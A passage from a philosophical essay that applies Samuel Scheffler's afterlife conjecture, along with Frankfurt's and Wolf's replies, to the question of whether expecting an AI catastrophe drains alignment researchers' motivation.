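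The writer refuses to accept that the other futures would be worthless, arguing that even in the worst of them the stars will still shine and whatever replaces humanity may have a completeness of its own. This argument is weak, because the dead can't benefit from the stars and nobody knows whether the machines would be conscious. Even a wonderful future for the machines would do nothing for the 8 billion people they had killed. The writer is more convincing about the harm of thinking only about futures in which one might win. People can avoid some of that harm by caring about things that have already happened or are happening now, which no later catastrophe can undo.

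### Scheffler's asteroid

A person can think that a good future is fairly likely and still feel as if it isn't there. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* describes how belief in an approaching catastrophe can make strangers, such as teenagers on their way to school, commuters and joggers, look like swimmers struggling against a tsunami they can't see. The essay's author doesn't want to pity them, partly because the prediction could be wrong and partly because, even if it is right, they might choose to do the same things if they knew.

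Samuel Scheffler, who proposed the permission to favour one's own interests, has a theory that might explain why their activities come to look pointless. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be horrified and would lose interest in much of what they do, even though the asteroid wouldn't shorten their own lives.

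Part of the horror would come from knowing that their children and friends would die in the collision. Scheffler removes this source of horror with a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but the last people will die of old age within about a century. He expects that people would still lose heart.

Some work would obviously lose its point. A cure for cancer may take decades to find, and there would be fewer and fewer patients to treat. Scheffler thinks scholarship, art and politics would suffer too, and perhaps even the pleasure of a good meal. People tend to see what they do as part of a human history that will continue, often without noticing. He thinks some things would still matter, since people would still want to relieve pain and comfort one another.

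Scheffler concludes that we are less selfish than we might think. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and most of us carry on despite knowing this. If the prospect of no new people being born would upset us more, then in one respect the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to us than our own survival. This fits awkwardly with the simple person-affecting view, since we may need the unborn even if we owe them nothing.

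All of this rests on a guess about how people would react, and Scheffler calls it a conjecture. In a reply published in the same book, Harry Frankfurt doubted that so many activities would stop mattering to people. People enjoy music, friendship and hard intellectual problems for their own sake, and those would be just as good if nobody came afterwards. Frankfurt's examples are persuasive, but they fit playing the piano better than building a flood wall, which is useful only if people are living behind it when the water rises.

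Susan Wolf, in her own reply, considered Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh at Alvy because the end is billions of years away. But if the end of humanity would make our projects pointless when it is near, it is hard to see why it would not also do so when it is far away. Either Alvy has a point, or we would be wrong to despair even if the end were near. Wolf hoped that people would get over their first shock and see that it was still worthwhile to make music and take care of one another.

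How soon the end comes can matter, though, because some activities depend on a longer future than others. Cancer research depends on there being patients to treat for several decades, and a flood wall depends on people living behind it for about a century, but neither depends on anyone being alive in a billion years. The engineer can therefore laugh at Alvy and still think that extinction in 2035 would make most of her work pointless. She would be wrong to think the same of a meal with friends, because its value doesn't depend on what happens after that evening.

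### Does belief in doom drain the will to prevent it?

If much of what people value depends on others living after them, preventing extinction should seem more important as the danger grows. A biologist in Scheffler's infertile world might well give up cancer research, but she would have an excellent reason to look for a cure for infertility. In James's novel, the government still tests healthy people for fertility twenty-five years after the last birth. Scheffler stipulates that the end is certain in both of his cases, so they show only what people might feel when nothing can be done.

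Scheffler's theory therefore explains some kinds of discouragement better than others. It predicts that the engineer will lose interest in flood defences if she comes to expect a catastrophe, much as Alex, who stopped running, lost interest in anti-ageing drugs. It doesn't predict that she will lose interest in alignment. If she does, it may be because she believes her work can't change anything, which was the student's worry when he wrote that his effect would round down to zero. A better estimate of what her work could achieve might help her, but arguments about the value of posterity would not.

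Scheffler's theory can explain more, because people rarely work to save humanity in the abstract. The engineer might be moved by imagining her grandchildren swimming in the river behind her flood wall. If she can no longer believe in that future, she may lose her motive for protecting it, even though her estimate of the danger hasn't changed and she would still call extinction terrible. In Scheffler's terms, she has lost confidence in the value of the things her alignment work is meant to save. Unlike the asteroid, AI also threatens her own life, so ordinary fear of death may add to the effect.

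She could try to find out which explanation fits by imagining that a colleague offered her a project with a one in ten chance of preventing the catastrophe. If she would start tomorrow, she still cares about the future and has only doubted that she could affect it. If neither the project nor dinner with friends appealed to her, illness would be a more likely explanation than philosophy. If she would enjoy the dinner but not care about the project, Scheffler's account may fit her. She might then do better with work that somebody will use next month, such as a test that a colleague needs, because it wouldn't require her to keep thinking about 2060.

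None of this research is experimental, and people who expect the worst respond in different ways. The student thought his chances of making a difference were close to zero and mourned a world he might lose, but he spent most of his days in the research building. He explained in a discussion under *You will be OK* that he intended to win in the worlds where winning is possible.
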